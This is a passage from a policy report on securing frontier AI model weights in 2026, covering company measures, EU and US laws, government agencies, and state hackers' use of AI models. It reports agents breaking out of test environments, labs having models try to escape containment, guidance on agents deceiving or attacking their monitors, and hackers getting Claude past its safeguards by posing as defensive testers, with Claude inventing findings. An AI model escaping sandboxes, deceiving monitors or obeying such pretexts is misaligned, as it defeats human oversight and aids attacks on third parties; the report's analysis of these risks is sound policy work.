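OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company now isolates programs written by models more strictly and has removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. It has also designed its network so that breaking into one part doesn't by itself give access to the internet. By November it had trained its frontier models with no live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). The company tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

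OpenAI also monitors the models as they work, which it says takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models themselves use. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that hour, a thief with a connection of 1 megabit per second could copy 450 megabytes, about 0.02 per cent of a two-terabyte file. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief could copy 450 gigabytes, which is more than a fifth of the file and enough for a complete compressed copy. Monitoring therefore protects the weights much better if the company also limits how fast data can leave.

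The network changes would hinder a human intruder as well as a model. The monitoring would help less against a human, because it examines what models write and do, and a spy can copy files with an administrator's ordinary tools without using a model.

Anthropic stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post from the end of August. In the October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its longer-term plans, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It has added the physical security of data centres to the list because it is building more of its own. The public version omits many details, partly to avoid informing attackers, so outsiders will have to rely on the company's own account of whether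 it has met the goal.

In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its examples don't include the security improvements due that July. Such systems could therefore arrive several months before the improvements.

Anthropic has also built prototype environments to measure how much work would slow down under extreme security. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though the prototypes had not focused on physical security. Another prototype checks that the model's answers come from the approved weights, which could reveal that someone had tampered with or replaced the model.

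### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for those models and their physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An explanatory passage mentions model theft, accidental leaks and attacks on the developer's systems, but the Act doesn't specify which attackers the protection must stop.

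A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories must list the attackers they intend to protect their models against. The list must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do. A developer whose models are likely to attract foreign intelligence services would have trouble leaving states off its list, but the code sets no minimum level of protection against state attackers.

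The code also lists specific measures, such as encrypting unreleased weights, recording every device that stores them and running background checks on staff who can access them. Signatories must report the theft of a model's weights within five days of learning about it. A company does not have to protect a model in this way if anyone can already download a more capable one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent out requests for information that month. It can fine a company that breaks the rules or gives a misleading answer to such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would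 be $600 million.

### California and other states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". External parties include foreign states, but the law doesn't require developers to be able to stop them.

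A company must follow the framework it has published. According to Stelling and colleagues, it risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may encourage companies to promise less, because a company that promises SL4 and falls short has probably broken the law, while a promise of "appropriate" security is hard to break.

There is some sign of this in how they organise their documents. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate framework and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May, keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU, describes encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs for access to unreleased weights, along with certification under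 common industry standards. These are real protections, but a company could have all of them and still be at SL2.

SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for espionage, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision. It might have to tell Brussels within five days under the EU code, and a listed company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, must tell its investors about any cyber incident serious enough to affect their decisions. But a privately held American developer could still keep such a theft from the public, much as OpenAI did with its 2023 breach.

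New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed California's law. The New York bill, as passed in June 2025, required companies to report theft of model weights if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. The state then amended the act to match California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

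Anthropic (2026) proposed a simpler rule in its June suggestions for federal legislation. Any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone has been harmed. This definition is better because a government that learns about a theft early may still be able to limit the damage.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December, the companies and the White House agreed on some deadlines, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then it is also to announce how it will monitor the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended,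 so that they do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

These milestones respond to the summer's incidents, and none mentions theft, insiders or foreign intelligence services. Some of the controls would help against theft anyway, particularly those that restrict a model's access to outside networks. But an auditor could find that a company had met every milestone without checking who can copy the weights.

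| Law or agreement | Attacker covered | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not specified | Training above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Named by the company; must include insiders and non-state attackers | Signature | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | State attorney general |
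| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, from 2027 | State regulator and attorney general |
| White House accord | None in the December milestones | Signature | Auditor hired by the company and a board committee |

### Incentives or mandates

A developer already has good reasons to protect its models. Theft could wipe out a lead worth billions of dollars, and business customers want to know that their data is safe. Companies will accept expensive delays without a legal order, as OpenAI did when it stopped training in August and September.

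But OpenAI did so after an embarrassing public incident. The theft of a model might never become public, and customers cannot punish a company for a theft they don't know about. Most of the harm may also fall on people outside the company. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a security programme costing $500 million a year would cut the annual chance of a theft from 10 to 5 per cent. The programme would save the developer an average of $100 million a year, so the developer would lose money by paying for it. Society as a whole would save an average of $1.1 billion a year, more than twice the programme's cost.

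Competition makes this worse, since a developer that spends more on security than its rivals may release its models later. Anthropic gave much the same reason for no longer promising to meet its highest standards alone. A mandate would help by imposing the cost on every developer the law covers. Leading companies now say they want one, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that voluntary commitments and individual company policies are not enough. These companies would also benefit, because one federal law would be easier to follow than many state laws, and large developers can bear the cost more easily than small ones.

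A mandate can do harm if it prescribes the wrong things. A list of required controls written today would probably not cover next year's attacks, and companies might put complying with it ahead of fixing known weaknesses. Publishing detailed defences would also help attackers. If a law required SL5 now, companies would need chips they cannot yet buy. National rules also don't bind foreign competitors.

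Thiergart suggested rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach a given security level. Electricity and building permits are scarce enough that this could work, but someone would still have to verify each developer's security level before granting the reward.

The strongest case is for mandates that provide information the market lacks. A law could require developers to report in confidence to a government agency every theft of weights and every serious attempt. It could also require them to say which attackers they claim they can stop, and to let testers they did not choose try to prove them wrong. Neither duty would prescribe particular controls or reveal a company's defences to the public. Officials would then know whether a developer that claims SL3 has reached it, and how much more it would take to stop a state.

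## What governments offer developers and ask in return

Supporters of public help argue that private companies lack three things they need to stop a foreign state: intelligence about their attackers, legal powers to act against them, and a commercial reason to pay for the highest level of protection. In the first week of June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to help willing developers with their security and to ask for early access to their most capable models.

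### What a company lacks

Intelligence agencies can intercept a foreign service's messages or recruit one of its officers, so they may learn about an operation before it starts. A developer sees little beyond its own premises and networks, and may never find out if one of its engineers meets a foreign intelligence officer on holiday.

The government's advantage is smaller for hacking, because Google and Microsoft see a great deal of it through their products. Google, for example, found UNC6508 and warned its victims. The developer usually knows more than the government about copying through a public interface, because the requests arrive on the developer's own servers.

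The claim about legal powers is the strongest. A company may not tap a suspect's phone, search his home or break into a server where a thief has stored the company's files. Google could suspend Linwei Ding's access, but only the FBI could search his house the day before his flight. Only a government can check job applicants against intelligence files or punish a foreign state.

The commercial argument, which is also made for mandates, is that a developer bears only part of the harm from an attack and competes with rivals that may spend less on security. The Institute for Progress applies this argument to sabotage in a plan for a national "sprint" on AI security. A foreign state might hide a back door in a model for use in a war, and the back door would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

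A law could oblige the companies to pay for the missing security, so taxpayers don't necessarily have to. Voluntary help also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because a company will accept a free briefing on Chinese hackers but may ignore advice that would delay its next model by three months.

### The help on offer

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains the main American offer. It gave the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. It does not require the agencies to report publicly on the partnerships, so outsiders can't easily tell how much help companies have received.

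Governments can offer developers threat intelligence, which is information about attackers' methods, tools and targets. Some of this is public. On 8 October, for example, the NSA announced an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government who steal sensitive data. A classified briefing could be more specific, perhaps identifying a compromised supplier, but only people with a security clearance could attend, and they might be unable to tell their own engineers why a part needed replacing. Agencies can get around this by telling developers what to do, such as block a network address, without revealing how they learned of the threat.

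Companies also need legal protection to share threat intelligence with the government and each other. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability and antitrust claims when they do. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Congress extended the law in February 2026 only until the end of September. A House bill would renew it and have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examine how well model weights are protected.

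The memorandum also offers to help companies vet staff, so they can decide whom to trust with their secrets. A security clearance instead lets someone see the government's secrets. Clearances are normally open only to American citizens, so they would exclude many of the researchers with access to the most valuable insights. Vetting could cover all staff, if the government is willing to tell a private employer what it knows about them.

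Government security testing can mean checking what a model can do, such as whether it can write an effective computer virus, or trying to break into the company that made it. Most government testing is of the first kind. The memorandum's "joint AI red-team exercises", in which a friendly team plays the attacker, could be either.

Offers of secure sites and joint funding are less developed. The memorandum calls for a roadmap for high-security AI computing facilities, but these are for the government's own use. It promises to help developers secure data centres and carry out research that "the private sector cannot undertake alone", but provides no new money. A Senate bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would require the NSA to write a playbook on stolen weights, insiders and espionage, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*.

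### What the memorandum asks for

The memorandum's demands apply to companies that sell AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. These companies include several of the developers most likely to want its help. Contracts must prevent companies from disabling a system that military users depend on, or from materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including this one. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence.

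The government has a reasonable interest in stopping a supplier from switching off a system during a war. But the rule could also slow urgent repairs. A developer that found a back door in its model would need approval before making a material change, unless the contract allowed for emergencies.

The exception for threat intelligence suggests that a company in a dispute over how the armed forces use its model could lose security help as well as sales. Withdrawing that help would be a mistake, because the company's weights would be just as valuable to a foreign state as before.

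### The agencies

Developers' main civilian contact is a centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agencies have started to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so the new name doesn't mean the centre has a superintelligent system to test.

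According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. It also examines foreign models for back doors and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The last task is in tension with the others, because a body that promotes American models has a reason to play down their faults.

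The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements also allow experts from across the government to conduct tests in classified settings.

Its leadership has been less steady. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took charge (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A developer deciding whether to share its secrets with the centre would have had reason to wonder who would be running it a few months later.

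The NSA's counterpart to NIST's centre, formerly the AI Security Center, is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. Before the name change, the NSA described the centre's goal as defending the nation's AI through collaboration driven by intelligence. It is better placed than NIST's centre to warn a developer about a foreign operation. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it sometimes has reason to keep quiet about a software flaw that a developer would want to fix. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the agency planned to start reorganising into five mission centres in October.

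CISA helps civilian agencies and the operators of services such as power and water with their cybersecurity. Its position is uncertain because Trump's June order gave it several tasks, but a later White House task force on AI security left it out. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

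Britain also has a civilian testing body and a security agency. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests advanced models, often before release and with the developer's agreement. The National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It advises organisations on their defences and helps them deal with serious attacks. Its help matters most for Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Neither body can block the release of a model.

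### Guidance for runaway agents

In October 2026, the two renamed American centres and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. That summer, agents had broken out of several companies' test environments. According to the National Law Review, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. The guidance counts actions as instructed even when the instructions come from an outsider, for instance through text hidden in a web page.

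A foreign spy who uses a company's agent to steal files therefore falls outside the definition, but many of the practices would still hinder the spy. Under them, companies should give agents as little access as possible, let them contact only approved addresses, keep logs that no one can secretly alter and set traps for agents that stray. Companies should also test whether an agent can deceive or attack the software that monitors it.

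After an incident, companies are supposed to keep any model weights and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) that an investigation needs. This could make theft easier, because each extra copy needs the same protection as the original and a busy response team may forget about one.

Companies are also encouraged to report incidents and near misses to both centres, beyond any reports the law requires. If they do, an agency could spot a weakness that several companies share.

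### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, three days before the memorandum. It mentions the theft of intellectual property but deals mainly with hostile use of models, above all the danger that they will make hacking easier.

It directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions than for the rest of the process, because a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them.

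The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A hospital network, for example, might get time to fix flaws in its software before hackers could use the same model to find them.

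Thirty days is about a sixth of a six-month lead over China. A developer loses less than the full thirty days, because it can keep using the model internally and run its own tests during that time.

The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. If two companies' models find the same flaw in a popular program, the clearinghouse can confirm that it is real, alert the program's maker once and help distribute the fix. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

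### Is it a licence?

The order says that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Officials therefore can't use that section to require a licence, but the disclaimer doesn't stop them from using other laws. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action took two of the most capable American models offline for 18 days that same month.

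The framework was due by 1 August. In the August essay *Locked Down*, Leicht wrote that the administration had refused to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) described it as a "de facto" licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because its early tests depend on American companies being free to provide their models.

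A voluntary framework works like a licence if companies believe the government will punish them for refusing to take part. They have some reason to believe this, since the government showed in June that it could take a model offline and it is also a large customer. But a company might join because it wants the NSA's opinion or a good relationship with officials, so taking part doesn't prove coercion. Better evidence would be whether a company that releases a model without review faces consequences.

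The government could settle part of the dispute by publishing the procedure, including who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal, while keeping its hacking tests secret. A start-up outside the discussions may not now know what officials expect from it.

### Making review compulsory

The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary review with a legal duty. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially changed version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned use.

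The NSA would have 30 days to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

Other proposals would also let the government stop a model. The Frontier Act would rely on audits and independent assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

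| Measure | Status | What the developer does | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June order | Unpublished as of October 2026 | May give up to 30 days' early access | Not under the order itself |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House in November 2026 | Gives the NSA access before release | Until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations, or the deadline passes |
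| Frontier Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Undergoes audits and assessments that vary with its size | If its conduct poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Meets a duty of care | If the model is unsafe |

The deadline in the American AI Security Act protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed NSA would let models through unexamined. If five developers each released or substantially changed a model six times a year, the agency would have 30 reviews to do a year. It would be working on two or three at any time if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60.

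Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about capacity, but the government grants clearances and could grant more.

His bill would do little directly about theft. The review MeriTalk describes covers what a model could help its users do, so a model could pass even if its developer protected the weights poorly. Since the NSA knows how foreign services steal files, it would make sense for the agency to examine the developer's defences during the same 30 days.

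Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a weaker form of pressure in May. A company could still release a model that failed a government safety review, but it would lose eligibility for government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The penalty would have little effect on a developer with few government customers.

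### Two programmes for protecting developers

The Institute for Progress wants the government to lead a two- to three-year effort to make SL5 possible. The plan aims for "optionality", meaning that the country should have the tools ready before deciding whether to use them. At least some of the people behind the plan helped create RAND's security levels, so the plan isn't an independent endorsement of those levels.

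The NSA would help companies check their software, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and prove mathematically that others work as intended. The government would also release some of its techniques for making hardware tamper-resistant. CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency would design screening for AI staff. This might require changes to employment law, and the plan cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.

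The most expensive part of the proposal is a set of government-owned SL5 data centres run jointly with companies, much as the Energy Department runs its national laboratories. The institute expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars. The work would start with a feasibility study and small prototypes that can run a finished model but not train one from scratch. In an emergency, a prototype could also house a model that its developer discovers is dangerous only after training it.

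The prototypes are the best idea in the plan. They would show whether people can work under SL5 conditions, and would cost far less than a full-scale site. The government should wait for those results before committing tens of billions.

The plan also calls for the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out test attacks on important AI systems every quarter. They would use secret software flaws, break into buildings and test what a dishonest employee could do. No commercial tester could imitate a state so well. But the plan also calls for companies to fix critical weaknesses quickly, so an agency that used a secret flaw in a test would soon be unable to use it elsewhere. The agencies would probably save their best tools for real targets, and the tests would then understate what a foreign state could do.

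In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The Institute for Progress doesn't go as far, leaving open whether the government would eventually require companies to use its tools, reward them for doing so or let them choose.

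If protecting developers is the government's responsibility, it's hard to justify helping only the companies that accept help, because one that refuses may hold the model a foreign state most wants. This is a strong argument for some minimum duty, though how much of a company's work the government should supervise is a separate question.

The two programmes also differ in who must act on them. Feldman and colleagues address the president, who can quickly order agencies to share intelligence, offer vetting and test defences. He needs Congress to fund new data centres or change employment law. The quick measures are also cheap, so a president could start with them while Congress considers the rest.

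### Another place to steal from

Developers that share secrets with the government give foreign states another place to look for them. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details and threat data held in federal systems could attract attackers.

Developers have reason to doubt that the US government can protect sensitive information. In 2015, it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, and officials linked the hackers to China. A foreign recruiter could use similar records on AI staff to find people with debts or relatives abroad. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

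Running a model on a government's classified network creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen, whereas testing it through a restricted connection to the developer's servers does not. Edwards reports that developers frequently give NIST's centre versions with reduced or no safeguards, so a thief who obtained such a copy wouldn't have to retrain it to remove them.

A government's help can be worth the risk of letting it keep a copy of a developer's model weights. Suppose the developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the government's copy has a separate 3 per cent chance of leaking. The combined risk is about 8 per cent. If the government's help reduces the developer's own risk to 1 per cent, the combined risk falls to about 4 per cent. If the government gives the same help without keeping a copy, the risk is 1 per cent. Officials should therefore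 test models on the developer's premises where they can. NIST's centre has been working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

### Independence and favouritism

Closer cooperation could also leave the public less informed. Hindustan Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that in June officials told NIST's centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the agencies put Trump's order into effect. The White House replied that the whole administration was working closely together. The centre's page has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after that report, so any ban either didn't last or didn't cover Chinese models.

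Companies may lose some independence too. Executives whose staff depend on clearances and secret briefings may hesitate to criticise the agencies that provide them. Agencies have a similar reason to soften their criticism of developers they rely on for early access.

Government help would also tend to favour the largest companies, which have staff who can deal with the NSA and would be the most likely users of a government-owned data centre. Fist, Khan and colleagues, also writing for the Institute for Progress, warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* against rules that could concentrate power in a few companies or put more careful developers at a disadvantage.

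Some favouritism is unavoidable, because few companies have models that a state would spend $100 million to steal. The government can limit it by publishing tools and hardware designs that smaller companies can use, and by charging large ones for services only they need. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues rated an online hub the most cost-effective measure, and it would be open to far more companies than a classified briefing.

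### Drift towards state control

Leicht expects governments to take control of advanced AI, as they did with tanks and supercomputers. He accepts that the security risks are real, but fears that the usual response will leave AI under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He describes this happening through a series of hurried decisions, often partly reversed, that each leave the state with a little more power, and he doesn't think officials are plotting it.

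The events of 2026 fit that description fairly well, but a few months is a short time from which to predict an outcome. Events could also take a different course, because Trump has dismissed developers' calls for a slowdown and his advisers have disagreed over how much testing to do.

LawAI, a research group, objects to officials using laws that were never written for advanced AI and giving the affected company no due process. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it. These safeguards need not slow the government in an emergency, since a court could review an order after it takes effect.

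Congress could also keep security help separate from decisions about release. A developer has a reason not to tell the NSA that a foreign intelligence service has broken into its network if the agency can then delay its next model. A law could require developers to report intrusions and forbid officials to use those reports as grounds for delaying unrelated models. Officials would still need the power to act if a report revealed an immediate danger, such as tampering with a model about to be released.

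## State hackers as users of AI, and limits on access

Foreign state hackers can use an AI model in their attacks without stealing it, by opening an account under a false name or by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. Companies and governments have therefore tried to control who may use the most capable models.

### The November 2025 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company published two months later, describes a spying operation against about thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a small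 number of them.

The hackers chose the targets and told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, while the hackers stepped in at a few decision points. The percentage is hard to interpret. If a model sends thousands of requests and a person makes five decisions, the model has done nearly everything by count, but the operation still depends on the person's decisions. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the hackers had to check its work.

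Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, over about ten days. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, it also notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, and updated its detection systems to recognise similar activity.

Several outsiders thought Anthropic had published too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the company had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack, like those Google later published for UNC6508. Anthropic also corrected its first account of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would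 regulate open models out of existence.

LeCun's suspicion about motive doesn't settle whether the campaign happened, and Anthropic was also admitting that spies had misused its own product. The company is well placed to know what Claude did, because the requests passed through its servers, but it is harder for it to tell who sent them or how much the hackers did with other tools. Its description of what Claude did therefore deserves more trust than its claim about who was responsible, for which it published no evidence that others can check.

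### Campaigns since then

Later reports from other companies make the general picture more credible. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding stolen code and the hackers' logs. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the Chinese operators used both Claude Code and a DeepSeek model. They breached government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked financial firms on three continents.

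A larger campaign followed in October. CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had breached nine of the targets, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a second model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

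A Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations also used Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the eight months or so to August. The security company TrendAI, which reviewed that case and others, found no evidence that Russian hacking operations run entirely without people. Feike Hacquebord, one of its researchers, said in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* that hackers working for a state can benefit from access to leading models without owning one.

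Less skilled attackers benefit as well. Anthropic's report also covers a group of Chinese undergraduates who built tools for exploiting software flaws, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The headline's claim is stronger than the other evidence supports. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft paper from the University of Surrey, point out that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. AI lets attackers try more of these weaknesses at once, but an organisation with good basic security is still hard to get into.

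### Banning accounts and publishing reports

Banning an account is the narrowest response, because it affects only the abuser. But hackers may already have stolen something by the time a developer recognises their campaign, and they can open another account the next day.

Threat reports make bans more useful because other companies can learn from them what to look for. But Anthropic's September report covers activity going back to December 2025, so the public learned of some cases up to nine months after the company stopped them. Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities when it thinks this is appropriate, and in June 2026 it promised to give the US government its threat reports before publication.

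### Excluding companies by country or ownership

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China even before the espionage campaign. In September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, wherever they operate. A Singapore firm that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese company, for example, can no longer be a customer. Anthropic argued that the parent company's government could force such firms to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

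The rule works best on lawful businesses whose owners appear in a company register. A Chinese technology company, for example, can no longer easily buy Claude through a foreign subsidiary. The rule works less well against a hacker with false papers, and Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in the same month that it announced the rule. Against hackers, the rule may help mainly indirectly, because a Chinese user must lie to get an account, and a company can close a fraudulent account without first proving what its owner was doing.

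### Letting defenders go first

A developer can also release a dangerous ability in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model only to selected organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company reported that this version, working on its own, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair such flaws before attackers had an equally good model.

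In June the company sold the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. The public got Fable 5, which uses classifiers (smaller AI systems) to check each request and pass risky ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small vetted group can use the model's full abilities.

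The value of the head start depends on how quickly organisations fix their software. Suppose Chinese developers match the restricted model after six months, and a hospital takes nine months to install a fix. Hackers then have three months to attack the hospital. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The best early users are therefore the makers of widely used software, who can write one fix for all their customers.

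Giving only some defenders early access means someone has to choose who gets it. The Hindustan Times article *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Foreign governments may see models under staged release as a threat. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to Chinese infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

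### Export control and the rule on weights

American export law requires a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides what needs one. The law also covers transfers inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a German engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Germany, called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to sharing technology with American citizens or permanent residents.

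BIS first tried to apply these controls to model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted chips, created a new export classification for the weights of the most capable closed-weight models. The rule covered sending someone the weights but not letting a customer use the model. It also left out open-weight models, since anyone could already download them.

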